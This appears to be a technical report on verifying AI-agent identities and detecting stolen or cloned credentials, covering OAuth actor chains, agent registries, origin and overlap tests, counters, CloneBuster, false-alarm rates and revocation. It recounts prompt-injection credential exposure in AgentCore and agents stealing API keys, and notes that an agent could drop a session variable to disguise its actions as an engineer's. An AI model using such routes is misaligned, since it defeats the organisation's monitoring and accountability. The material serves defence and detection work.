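OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, can add this information. An agent gives its current token to a token server and receives a new one for the next step. The new token can include an actor claim, `act`, which identifies who is acting for the person or system in the subject field, `sub`. The billing agent's token might contain:

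```
{
  "sub": "manager-priya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  }
}
```

The billing agent is the current actor, working on the manager's behalf, and the refund agent acted before it. The order service should therefore compare `billing-agent` with the sender's attested identity. Comparing the manager's name with the certificate would produce a false mismatch.

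RFC 8693 requires recipients to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as informational. The token server signs the finished token, but the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. The order service is therefore relying on the token server for the claim that the refund agent was involved. A monitor with access to the billing agent's connection logs could confirm that claim by looking for a request made with the refund agent's SVID just beforehand.

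Implementations also differ in how they use the fields. Red Hat's demonstration puts the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, the reverse of the order in RFC 8693. A monitor built for the standard order would wrongly identify Alice as acting for the agent, so it needs a record of which order each token server uses.

Two individual proposals, neither of them a finished standard, offer ways to make these chains more consistent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving and checking a chain through successive exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain the recipient sees.

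Salowey and colleagues require that recipients be able to tell whether an agent is acting on its own initiative or doing delegated work. The billing agent could use a separate identity for its nightly invoice check. If it reused the manager's last token instead, the check would appear in the logs as the manager's request, though the manager never asked for it.

### Progress on the IETF drafts

The WIMSE documents are at different stages. Last call is the working group's final round of review before it sends a document on for approval.

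| Draft | What it covers | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The overall design, including audit records | Version 08, from July 2026, still current in late November |
| Workload credentials | Identity certificates and tokens | In last call in July |
| Proof token | Showing that the sender holds an identity token's key | Version 02, published on 27 August |
| HTTP signatures | Signing the parts of a request directly | In last call by early September |
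| Agent authentication | Applying existing standards to AI agents | Adopted by the working group by September |

The IETF working group's July slides record the credentials draft's last call, and the group discussed HTTP signatures on its mailing list in early September. At the July meeting, contributors to the credentials and proof token drafts hoped to finish both before the next meeting, in San Francisco in November.

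The details were still changing in late summer. Version 02 of the proof token draft moved the token from its own message header to the standard `Authorization` header, so software written for the previous version would look for it in the wrong place. The retailer could reasonably use these drafts inside its own network, where it can update both ends together. Asking an outside payment processor to keep up would be harder.

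### Agents on engineers' laptops

Steele's design for tracing coding agents in AWS logs depends on a session number from an environment variable, so the company's identity provider needs evidence that the number is accurate. A credential program on the laptop reads the variable and reports the agent's name and session number to the provider. The provider then uses App Attest, which Apple brought to the Mac in macOS 27, to check that the report came from an unaltered copy of the program.

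The program's private key stays in the Mac's security chip, where other software can't use it, so an agent can't send a false report by writing its own program.

Steele's example log entry identifies the agent as Amp and gives its session number and the laptop's serial number. Its `agent_evidence: env` field shows that the agent's name came from an environment variable. Most audit logs would benefit from a field like this, because an investigator could see at once whether a name came from an SVID, a verifier or the agent itself.

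App Attest verifies the program that made the report, but the agent's name is still self-reported. Steele acknowledges that a malicious agent could start the tool without the variable and detach it from the agent's process, making the activity look like the engineer's. Conversely, an engineer who deleted a storage bucket could set the variable by hand to make the deletion look like the agent's work.

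Steele suggests that a company could let engineers read certain files but refuse the same request from their agents. This policy would give weak protection, since an agent could get past it by removing the variable. Steele also warns that AI wrote all the demonstration code and that no one has reviewed it closely.

### Keeping the registry accurate

The comparison rule is only as reliable as the registry it uses. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The advice tells organisations to keep a trusted registry, link each identity to authorised roles and periodically reconcile the registry with the agents that are running.

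Reconciling the registered agents with the live ones produces three groups: agents that are both registered and live, agents that are only registered, and agents that are only live. If the retailer's website team shuts down the search agent but forgets to remove its entry, that agent is only registered. The trial agent is still running, so its group depends on whether it is registered.

| Group | Agents | What the retailer should do |
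|---|---|---|
| Live but not registered (*L* − *R*) | Trial | Find the owner, then register or stop it |
| Registered but not live (*R* − *L*) | Search | Remove the entry if the agent has retired |
| Registered and live (*R* ∩ *L*) | Refund, billing | Compare their permissions and software with the approved versions |

The search agent's leftover entry could let a thief with an old search-agent credential pass the comparison while that credential is still valid. Removing the entry prevents this.

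The agencies don't say how often to reconcile. A daily snapshot would miss most short-lived agents. If an agent runs once for ten minutes at a random time, the chance that a daily snapshot includes it is 10/1,440, or about 0.7%. The retailer should instead check a log of every workload that has started since the last reconciliation. That log will still omit agents that run on laptops or other companies' services, so the retailer also needs to look for unfamiliar identities in the records of the services that agents call.

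The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the registry. A literal list of keys would be hard to maintain with SPIRE, which replaces certificates and their keys about every half hour. If the refund agent runs on five machines, it would need about 240 new keys a day. Registering the agent's SPIFFE ID and the authority that may issue its certificates, and refusing any key without a valid certificate from that authority, would be more practical.

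An agent's registration can also change after it connects. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permissions it checked at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of its components can therefore use account functions that should have required a new check. The agencies recommend a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and continuous checks of identity and permission. For the order service, this means applying the comparison rule to each request, even on an authenticated connection.

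They also recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents and services, partly to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that a sender can't later deny sending a message. Mutual TLS doesn't provide this by itself. The sender signs only the start of the connection, and both ends hold the keys that protect the later messages, so the order service could have fabricated its record of a request. To prove to an outsider what the refund agent sent, the retailer would need a signature on the message itself.

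The agencies want organisations to log changes to identities and privileges, and to audit them regularly for drift, impersonation and misconfiguration. Drift is a gradual departure from what the organisation approved. The billing agent might start with permission to read invoices, gain permission to edit them during an urgent repair and still have it months later. Its name and certificate would still match, so the retailer would find the change only by comparing the agent's current permissions with its registry entry.

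The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' own reports with system logs. If the refund agent reports 50 order lookups in an hour but the order service records 80 under the agent's SVID, someone should investigate the 30 unreported lookups. The agent may have failed to log them, or another program may be using its credential.

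## Finding one identity in use in two places

If a thief copies the refund agent's private key and certificate onto another machine, each of the thief's requests will pass all the order service's checks. A monitor can detect the copying only by comparing one request with another, or with a record of where the credential came from.

Engineers have developed several ways to make this comparison.

| Method | What the monitor compares | What suggests a copy |
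|---|---|---|
| Origin against use | Where a credential came from and where someone uses it | Use from an unexpected machine, network or account |
| Overlap | When an instance's keys, hosts and sessions are active | Two active at once |
| Counters | A number that rises with each request | A number that repeats or falls |
| Witnesses | Reports sent to random members of a network | Conflicting reports that reach the same member |
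| Clone detection in enclaves | Delays in reading a processor's cache | Interference from an identical program |

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on AI agents. The evidence comes from cloud servers, login devices, sensor networks and software running in trusted hardware. It should apply reasonably well to agents that run as ordinary workloads, each with its own key, and less well to agents that share a process or last only a few seconds.

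### Comparing origin with use

Programs on an AWS virtual machine get temporary credentials from Amazon's metadata service. Normally only programs on that machine should use them, so a call made with them from anywhere else suggests theft.

The obvious test is to list all the company's network addresses and flag calls from any other. This was impractical at Netflix, where, according to the security news site Duo, the engineer William Bengtson counted hundreds of thousands of servers and about 4,000 deployments a day. In 2018, Bengtson, in *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*, described a method that needs no such list. It uses the CloudTrail log:

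1. When a credential first appears in the log, the monitor records the address it came from.
2. The monitor compares the address on each later call with the recorded one.
3. If the addresses differ and no known network change explains it, the monitor raises an alert.
4. When the credential expires, the monitor deletes the record.

For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

```
09:14:20   credential=C1   from=203.0.113.10   first use, address recorded
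09:31:05   credential=C1   from=203.0.113.10   match
09:47:52   credential=C1   from=198.51.100.7   alert
```

This method assumes that the first user of a credential is the legitimate one. If the thief uses it before the refund agent does, the monitor records the thief's address, and the agent's next call sets off the alert. Investigators would still learn that two places had used the credential, though they might at first suspect the wrong one. If the agent never used its credential, there would be no alert. A patent application by Bengtson, Behrens and McPeak (2019), *Detecting Credential Compromise In A Cloud Resource*, begins earlier, when the server starts up with a specified network address, so a record made then would not depend on who called first.

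Shared addresses are harder to deal with. If all the retailer's machines reach AWS through one gateway, their calls come from the same address, so a thief's calls from any of those machines look like the refund agent's.

The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Netflix later blocked the use of its AWS credentials outside its own environment and treated refused attempts as a sign of either an attack or a developer having trouble. Blocking is better than detection where the retailer can do it, because an alert comes only after the thief's first successful call.

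### Amazon GuardDuty

AWS customers no longer have to build this test themselves. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, compares where AWS issued a credential with where someone uses it. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists alerts for three kinds of workload, including ECS, Amazon's container service, and Lambda, which runs a customer's code on demand.

| Credential belongs to | Use from outside AWS | Use from another AWS account |
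|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Alert | Alert |
| ECS task | Alert | Alert |
| Lambda function | Alert | Not listed |

Until January 2022, GuardDuty alerted customers only when someone used a virtual machine's credentials outside AWS. A thief could avoid the alert by using the stolen credentials on a machine rented from Amazon. AWS (2022) added the second test, shown in the last column, to make this harder.

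GuardDuty compares accounts, so it would not raise either alert if someone took the refund agent's credential and used it on the marketing tool's machine in the same account. To detect this, the retailer would need to compare individual machines or workloads.

The alerts can also stop while the activity continues. If GuardDuty keeps observing calls from the same outside host or account, its machine-learning model starts to treat them as expected and stops generating findings for that source. The model reassesses these sources as behaviour changes. This reduces false alarms from customers who route traffic through another account or an office gateway, but a thief might keep making calls after the alerts stop if nobody investigates the early ones.

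Coverage also depends on the logs. These findings draw on CloudTrail's records of management calls and of access to S3, Amazon's file storage. A thief who used a credential only to read a database might make neither kind of call.

The retailer could run a similar test on its SVIDs. The SPIRE server records which daemon obtained each certificate, and each certificate has a serial number. If the order service logs the serial number and the caller's address, a monitor can check whether the certificate is being used on the machine whose daemon obtained it. The monitor would need an up-to-date list of machines and their addresses. Callers would also have to connect directly, since a gateway hides their addresses.

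### The AgentCore credential exposure

In October 2026, the security company Zenity reported that a single prompt could have exposed the temporary credentials of an agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, AgentCore used an old version of the metadata service. An attacker could trick an agent into requesting its own credentials from that service and passing them on.

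The default permissions made this much worse. According to SC Media, an attacker with one agent's credentials could have found other agents in the same account and region, downloaded their container images, inspected their source code and read their stored conversations. The article does not report an actual theft.

Zenity told AWS about the problem in December 2025. By February 2026, AgentCore used only the newer metadata service, but AWS did not deal with the excessive permissions until September.

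An origin test could not have detected the first step, because an agent is entitled to request its own credentials. Whether it would have detected anything afterwards depends on how the attacker used those credentials.

| Where the attacker uses the credential | What an origin test would show |
|---|---|
| A computer outside AWS | A mismatch on the first logged call |
| The attacker's own AWS account | A mismatch, if the monitor knows who owns each address |
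| Another workload in the victim's account | A mismatch only if the monitor distinguishes between workloads |
| The original agent, which the attacker is controlling | No mismatch |

So the test would have caught a careless thief, though possibly after the thief had downloaded another agent's source code. Customers could not have relied on GuardDuty to run this test, because its documented findings cover virtual machines, ECS tasks and Lambda functions but not AgentCore.

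A separate set of AgentCore flaws illustrates the last row of the table. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described how a malicious package name could run commands inside an agent's sandbox, an isolated area for running code, and reach the credentials there. AWS has since fixed the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that, according to BeyondTrust, the attacker's activity could resemble the application's own in AWS logs. Calls from inside the sandbox pass an origin test because they come from the expected place, so the monitor would have to detect that the calls themselves were unusual.

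Static API keys are also difficult, because they have no place of issue for a monitor to compare with where they are used. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in October and November 2026 in which attackers' agents took keys from exposed AI applications, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. The attackers then used the pooled keys to pay for the language models used in further thefts. A key's provider could still compare new callers with past ones, but it would have to guess whether an unfamiliar caller was a thief or the customer's new server.

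Amazon instead discovered the campaign through requests that the attackers' agents sent to decoys Amazon had disguised as popular AI services. Those requests contained records of the agents' operations.

### Looking for overlap

In an overlap test, the monitor looks for two keys, hosts or sessions in use at the same time under an identity that should have only one. The test needs no record of where a credential came from. The identity must belong to a single instance, because containers that share a role routinely use it at the same time.

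The main difficulty is key renewal, which also produces two keys for one instance. Suppose the refund container that started at 09:14 has its own instance identity and a one-hour certificate. SPIRE replaces the certificate and its key after half an hour, and the monitor allows two minutes for the switch to the new key.

| Time | Host | Key | New connection | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
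| 09:14 | A | K1 | Order service | Normal start |
| 09:44 | A | K2 | Order service | Expected renewal |
| 09:45 | A | K1 | Payment processor | Part of the program was still using the old key |
| 09:58 | B | K1 | Payment processor | Probable copy |
| 10:05 | A | K2 | Order service | The original is still running |

The overlap between two keys runs from the later of their first uses to the earlier of their last uses:

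overlap = min(last₁, last₂) − max(first₁, first₂)

At 09:45 the monitor has recorded K2 only once, so the overlap is still zero. Another connection with K2 just afterwards would make it one minute, which is within the allowance. The connection at 09:58 extends K1's use, and once the monitor records K2 again at 10:05, the overlap is 14 minutes. The monitor does not have to wait until then, because K1 has come back after its replacement and on a different host, and each of these is suspicious on its own.

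The table lists only new connections because a connection opened with K1 may legitimately stay open for hours after the renewal. A monitor that counted every request would falsely report a copy whenever a connection stayed open after its key was renewed.

If the thief had used K1 on host B at 09:30, before the renewal, the monitor would have seen only one key. It therefore has to compare hosts too, and the platform's records should show whether the container has moved. A thief who stays on host A and obtains a fresh certificate from the daemon may use a different key at the same address. The monitor would then need SPIRE's records to tell whether SPIRE issued one or two certificates at the last renewal.

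GuardDuty applies an overlap test to people by reporting when the same user logs in to the AWS console successfully several times, at around the same time, from different parts of the world. This works because a person can't be in London and Singapore within twenty minutes. An agent's traffic can easily leave through gateways in both cities, so for agents the host or workload is a better guide than geography.

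Most of these comparisons require records from several services. In the timeline, the order service recorded only host A, and the payment processor recorded only old-key connections after the renewal. Neither service's records are enough to reconstruct the whole sequence. The services' clocks also need to agree closely, because an error of three minutes would make an ordinary renewal appear to exceed the two-minute allowance.

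A thief can avoid overlap by waiting for the original to stop. If the refund container shuts down at 11:00 and someone uses its key at 11:10, only one copy is active at a time. The monitor can catch this by comparing each request with the platform's list of running containers. This check is especially useful with the AWS preview's twelve-hour certificates.

The test also fails if sub-agents borrow their parent's identity, because honest work then looks like copying.

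### Counters that fall out of step

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and hardware security keys, lets a device include a counter with each signature and raise it every time it signs. The website stores the last number it received and expects the next to be higher. If the new number is the same or lower, two devices may be using the same key.

The refund agent could do the same with its requests. Suppose its counter is at 100 when a thief copies the whole container, including the key and the counter.

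| Request | If the original is still running | Result | If the original has stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Copy sends 101 | Accept | Copy sends 101 | Accept |
| Second | Copy sends 102 | Accept | Copy sends 102 | Accept |
| Third | Original sends 101 | Alarm | Copy sends 103 | Accept |

In the first case the genuine agent triggers the alarm because the thief was quicker. The service can detect that two copies exist but can't use the numbers to identify the genuine one.

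A thief cannot avoid detection by choosing different numbers. Suppose the original last sent *s* and increases its counter by one for each request. The service will accept the copy's request only if its number is at least *s* + 1, and the service then stores that number. When the original next sends *s* + 1, it is no longer higher than the stored number, so the service raises an alarm.

That argument holds only if the agent keeps a separate counter for each service. With one counter for all services, the refund agent might send 101 to the payment processor, use 102 to 110 elsewhere and return to the processor with 111. A copy could send the processor any number from 102 to 110 in the meantime without causing a conflict. The services would have to share their records to discover that a number had been used twice.

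If the original sends no messages, the counter gives no warning, as the last two columns of the table show. This may happen because the thief has shut the original down or because it has no customers overnight. The retailer could have each instance send a signed message every five minutes, even when it has no work. A copy would then cause a conflict within about five minutes while the original was running, and missing messages would alert the retailer if the original stopped.

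WebAuthn treats a counter that fails to rise as a warning, not proof, that a key was copied. Requests sent in parallel may arrive out of order, and an agent restored from a snapshot will reuse old numbers even if nobody has stolen its key. Some devices always send zero, including many that synchronise passkeys between a person's phone and laptop, because those copies are legitimate. Forty refund containers sharing one key would have the same problem, so each needs its own key and counter.

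OAuth has a related method for refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. The token server can replace the refresh token at every use and cancel the old one. If a thief and the refund agent both hold the same token, whichever uses it second will present a cancelled one. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth recommends cancelling the current token when this happens, because the server can't tell which of the two is the thief. The method suits agents well because many already use OAuth, but the thief again goes unnoticed if the refund agent never uses its copy.

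### Random witnesses

The tests described so far work best when one monitor can collect everyone's records. Sensor networks often have no such monitor. They consist of many small radio devices, perhaps scattered over a battlefield or a forest, that pass messages to one another. An attacker who captures one device can copy its keys into other devices and add these to the network at different locations.

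In *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* (2005), Parno, Perrig and Gligor proposed a way for the devices to find these copies themselves. Each device signs a statement of its location, and its neighbours forward the statement to randomly chosen devices, called witnesses. If a witness receives statements that put the same device in two places, it sends both to the rest of the network as evidence. The other devices can check the signatures and stop dealing with the copied identity.

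The chance of detection follows from a short calculation. Suppose the network has *n* members and each report goes to *w* random witnesses. After the first report, a witness chosen at random for the second has a chance of *w*/*n* of already holding the first, and a chance of 1 − *w*/*n* of not holding it. The second report has *w* witnesses, so the chance that none of them holds the first is about

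(1 − *w*/*n*)^*w* ≈ exp(−*w*²/*n*)

The approximation works because 1 − *x* is close to exp(−*x*) when *x* is small. The chance of detecting the conflict is therefore about 1 − exp(−*w*²/*n*). For a network of 10,000 members:

| Witnesses for each report | *w*²/*n* | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |
| 300 | 9 | 99.99% |

The network can detect 98% of conflicts if each report reaches only 2% of the members. Shared birthdays are surprisingly common in small groups for the same reason. Because *w* is squared, using many witnesses once is more efficient than using a few repeatedly. Four rounds with 100 fresh witnesses each would also detect 98% of conflicts, but would take twice as many messages as one round with 200.

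Copying is easier to detect when an identity has more copies. Three conflicting reports form three pairs, and both reports in any one pair can reach the same witness, so sending each report to 100 witnesses would give a detection rate of about 95%, compared with 63% for two reports.

The formula assumes that every witness is honest and reachable. If half of them ignore or lose reports, the expected number of useful meetings halves, and the detection rate with 200 witnesses falls from 98% to about 86%. The formula also assumes that an attacker cannot choose the witnesses, because an attacker who chose them could send the two reports to separate groups.

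If all 10,000 members issue a report and each report goes to 200 witnesses, the network has to deliver two million copies, compared with 10,000 for a central log. Parno and colleagues reduce the traffic with a second design, in which the devices that relay a report also store it. If the routes of two conflicting reports cross, the device where they cross detects the conflict.

A group of companies whose agents trade with one another could adapt the idea. The payment processor might tell random members of the group that it saw a certain instance of the refund agent on host B at 09:58. Another service might report the same instance on host A a minute later. A member that received both reports could then alert the retailer.

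Sensors usually stay in place, but a virtual machine may move between hosts, so the witness would have to check for a legitimate move before raising an alarm. The reports would also reveal to other companies who was doing business with whom. If the thief's only customer was a dishonest company that sent no reports, the witnesses would have nothing to compare.

The group could instead choose the witnesses by hashing the agent's identity. Reports about the same instance would always go to the same few members, so an honest witness would be certain to receive both. But an attacker could also work out which members to compromise, which is a serious concern in a field of unattended sensors. Established companies are harder to take over, so this simpler arrangement may be good enough for them, and a shared log may be simpler still.

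### Copies inside trusted hardware

Hardware that never releases a private key stops a thief from copying the key to another machine, but it may not stop a second copy of the program from using the key on the same machine. Intel SGX runs protected programs called enclaves and lets them save encrypted data to disk. The encryption key can depend on the chip and the program's measurement, a hash of its initial contents. If the machine's operator starts the same program twice, both enclaves can read the same saved data, and SGX provides no way to tell them apart.

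Suppose the refund agent ran in an enclave that limited it to £500 of refunds a day. A dishonest operator could start two enclaves from the same saved record and split the customers between them. Each enclave would count only its own payments, so together they could pay out £1,000 a day.

*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 (19%) vulnerable to attacks of this type. Eleven had no protection against an operator who gives different customers different versions of an application's state. The other three used a counter that only goes up, which stops an operator from restoring old data but not from running two enclaves at once.

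The vulnerable applications failed in different ways. In some databases, one customer could miss another's updates because they were connected to different copies. Applications that saved data could end up with several valid versions of it. In services that hide who sent a request, the operator could make users easier to identify by splitting them into smaller groups.

None of the seven machine-learning systems in the survey was among the 14 vulnerable ones. This is only slightly reassuring about agents, because an agent that remembers its conversations or keeps track of a spending limit has more in common with the vulnerable databases. Briongos and colleagues also had to rely on the descriptions in the original papers where source code was unavailable. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) gives the same figures, 14 out of 72, so it should not count as a second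 survey. It argues that developers largely dismiss the risk of cloning.

Briongos and colleagues also carried out the attack on BI-SGX, an open-source system for analysing private data. An earlier team had proposed a counter to give each stored item a unique number. Suppose the counter stands at 7:

1. The first enclave raises the counter to 8, and the operator pauses it.
2. The second enclave raises the counter to 9.
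3. The operator lets both continue, and both read the counter as 9.
4. Each enclave saves a different item under the number 9.

Both items look valid, so the operator can choose which one a researcher's query will use. The counter never went backwards, but it was vulnerable because each enclave raised it in one step and read it in another, which left time for the second enclave to act in between.

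A trusted outside service could track how many enclaves exist, but Briongos and colleagues argue that such a service is often hard to find. Their alternative, CloneBuster, lets an enclave look for copies of itself using the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the machine share. The cache is divided into sets, each of which could hold 16 blocks of data on the test machine.

Every enclave with the same software fills part of the same group of sets and repeatedly measures how quickly it can read its data back. Suppose each one takes 12 of the 16 places. A single enclave fits, and its reads stay fast. Two enclaves need 24 places, so they keep pushing out each other's data, and the slow reads reveal the copy. The operator can't hide the copy by assigning it to other sets, because the enclave monitors every set the operating system could give it.

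CloneBuster can also allow a fixed number of copies. If a set has *W* places and the owner permits *N* enclaves, each should take *m* places, where

*W*/(*N* + 1) < *m* ≤ *W*/*N*

All *N* enclaves then fit, but one more does not. With 16 places and two permitted enclaves, *m* can be 6, 7 or 8. If the retailer spread its forty refund agents over five machines, eight to a machine, *m* would be 2. Some numbers of enclaves, such as seven, don't work, because *m* would have to be a whole number above 2 and no greater than 2.29.

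In tests, a neural network classified the pattern of fast and slow reads. The error rates below are for enclaves that took 12 places. The busy machine was running image-processing software at near full capacity.

| Length of observation | Error | Idle machine | Busy machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed copy | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| 1 | False alarm | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| 1,024 | Missed copy | Less than 0.1% | 1.0% |
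| 1,024 | False alarm | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Longer observation makes the test much more accurate, and CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4%. These are good results for a method that needs no outside help. But the tests in the table used settings that allow only one enclave, so they don't show how well the method would count eight refund agents.

The security analysis also leaves some gaps. An operator who interferes with the enclave's timing might make slow reads look fast. Briongos and colleagues suggest a remedy, but the prototype does not defend against this. They are also unsure whether CloneBuster can detect every strategy in which the operator repeatedly interrupts one of the copies. An operator can also cause a false alarm by deliberately filling the cache. This would stop the agent but would not let a copy run unnoticed.

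CloneBuster depends on details of SGX and Intel's caches, so the retailer could not use it in an AMD confidential virtual machine without adapting it. It also checks only one machine at a time. If an operator ran a second refund agent on another server with its own valid credentials, the two agents would not share a cache and CloneBuster would miss the second one. The retailer would have to find it in its records of where each instance runs.

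## False alarms, delay and response

If a monitor finds the refund agent's old key on an unfamiliar machine, that is good reason to suspect theft. But the retailer adds, moves and replaces containers all day, and many of those changes also look like theft.

### Innocent causes

One of the causes below is failover, in which a spare system takes over when the main one fails. Another is blue-green deployment, in which the operator runs the old and new versions of a program side by side, then switches traffic to the new one.

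| Cause | What the monitor observes | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Autoscaling | 46 refund containers instead of 40 | The platform's scaling log |
| Failover | The agent stops in London and appears in Dublin | The log of the failure and the switch |
| Blue-green deployment | Two image hashes under one name | The release record, with both hashes |
| Shared network addresses | One container at two addresses, or forty at one | The gateway's connection log |
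| Clock error | A key in use before SPIRE issued it | The machines' clock-synchronisation logs |
| Late logs | A container active after it stopped | The time of each event, beside the time its log entry arrived |
| Stale registry | A live agent with no entry | The approval for the agent's launch |

A record should clear an alarm only if it accounts for everything the monitor observed. If the scaling log lists six new containers and the monitor counts seven, one is still unexplained. A thief might wait for a busy Saturday or a new release, when nobody is surprised by an unfamiliar instance.

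The monitor can avoid some false alarms by waiting for late log entries, but a five-minute wait also gives every thief five more minutes.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the retailer's agents generate 10 million identity events a day, 10 of which are fraudulent. The monitor raises an alarm when a credential appears at an unfamiliar address. This test catches 99% of fraudulent events and wrongly flags 0.01% of honest ones.

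On an average day it produces 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The test is accurate, but legitimate events outnumber fraudulent ones by a million to one. For half the alarms to be real, the test must wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate event in a million. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the retailer needs about 21 people working eight-hour days.

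The retailer could instead investigate only when a second test also flags the event. Suppose it adds a test for unusual requests, such as a refund to a card other than the one used to pay for the order. This test catches 90% of fraudulent events and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. An honest container's move to a new address has no effect on which card a customer used, so the two tests rarely flag the same honest event.

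A test for unfamiliar cities might have the same error rates as the address test when used alone. But a failover to Dublin changes both the address and the city, so it can trigger false alarms from both tests. For example, the city test might also flag 30% of the address test's false alarms.

| What triggers an alarm | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
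| Unfamiliar address | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Unfamiliar address and unusual request | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Unfamiliar address and unfamiliar city | 8.9 | 300 | 3% |

The value of an extra signal depends on how much more often it appears in real thefts than in the existing test's false alarms. Unusual requests appear in 90% of thefts and 1% of false alarms, while unfamiliar cities appear in 90% of thefts and 30% of false alarms. SC Media's *Preparing for AI-enabled incidents* similarly says that requiring two people to approve a payment gives limited protection if both rely on the same channel and an attacker can fake messages on it.

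Requiring two signals means missing about one more fraudulent event a day. That matters little if all ten events come from one thief, because the monitor only has to catch one event, but it matters more if they are ten separate thefts.

### Mismatches with a definite answer

An unfamiliar address only makes theft more likely. A request signed with a key that no registered authority has certified breaks a rule no matter who sent it, so the order service can refuse it without estimating how common theft is.

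A definite mismatch can still be a false alarm if a record is wrong. For example, if SPIRE starts signing certificates with a new key while the order service still has the old trust bundle, every honest agent with a new certificate will fail verification at once. An engineer can stop these alarms by updating the bundle, whereas the address test will produce another thousand false alarms the next day.

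The retailer could reasonably refuse requests with a definite mismatch automatically and use the statistical alarms to decide what its staff should investigate first.

### How long a stolen credential works

A stolen credential works until it expires or until revocation takes effect, whichever comes first:

exposure = min(remaining lifetime, detection delay + revocation delay)

Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before it expires. The table assumes that the thief copies the credential just after it is issued and that revocation takes effect as soon as the retailer detects the theft. In the last row, revocation also blocks renewal.

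| Credential | Detection after ten minutes | Detection after one day | No detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 90 days | 10 minutes | 1 day | 90 days |
| One hour, and the thief can renew it | 10 minutes | 1 day | No limit |

If detection takes ten minutes, the one-hour credential is no safer than the 90-day one, but it is safer when detection is slow. A thief who sends one £180 refund a minute would take £1,800 in ten minutes, £10,800 in an hour and £259,200 in a day. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

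A short-lived credential is in effect permanent if a thief can renew it, as an OAuth refresh token allows. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft for NIST, recommend extra controls when software rather than a person uses refresh tokens, including compromise detection and a register of approved devices. A thief who copies an SVID to another machine can't renew it there, because SPIRE's daemon serves only the machine it runs on. But an intruder who stays on the refund agent's machine may be able to keep getting new SVIDs.

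Stealing an issuer's signing key is worse still, because the thief can create new tokens at will. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. After such a theft, the issuer has to withdraw the key, which also invalidates the legitimate tokens signed with it.

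### Why revocation takes time

Revocation has no effect on a service that has not received notice of it. The payment processor can check a JWT with only the issuer's public key, so it may keep accepting a token that the retailer has revoked. For this reason, AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes* notes that OAuth's revocation standard does not necessarily cover signed tokens.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid also accept that immediate, global revocation is not always possible. They recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour and that refresh tokens be used to obtain new ones. The issuer can then cut off a thief by refusing the next renewal. The thief may still have a token with nearly an hour left, so a theft detected after ten minutes could give the thief up to 70 minutes of access.

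Services can shorten this delay by consulting a list of revoked tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest that issuers consider the Token Status List, an IETF specification still in draft when they wrote. *Notification of Revoked Tokens in ACE* (Tiloca, 2025), an IETF standard published in June 2025, lets small devices that connect only intermittently and need longer-lived tokens request such a list. If the processor fetched a list every five minutes, a revocation could take five minutes to reach it.

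NIST and CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the final version of the token guidance in September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that this version adds references to standards for revoking tokens and sharing security signals.

Open connections need separate attention, because a thief who is already connected may remain connected after the revocation unless the service closes the connection.

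### Responding to a probable theft

Suppose the old key has appeared on host B and the platform has no record of the refund container moving there. The retailer should:

1. preserve the logs and, if possible, a copy of the affected container
2. re-attest the original container on host A, with a fresh nonce
3. revoke the affected instance's credential and close its connections
4. block renewal
5. trace the sub-agents and tokens that received authority from it.

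The retailer should copy the records first because stopping a container can destroy its memory and temporary files. If the agent can move money, the retailer should suspend that permission while it makes the copies. CISA preserved evidence in a similar way after its cloud keys appeared in a contractor's public code repository in May 2026. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* that the agency hid the repository but kept a copy, took its development environment offline, reset the credentials and revoked the responsible person's access.

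Older logs matter too, because a victim may learn of an incident months later. An executive at the security company Mitiga says in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI notified Australia of one agent's breach after 84 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm another breach that affected three companies. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days.

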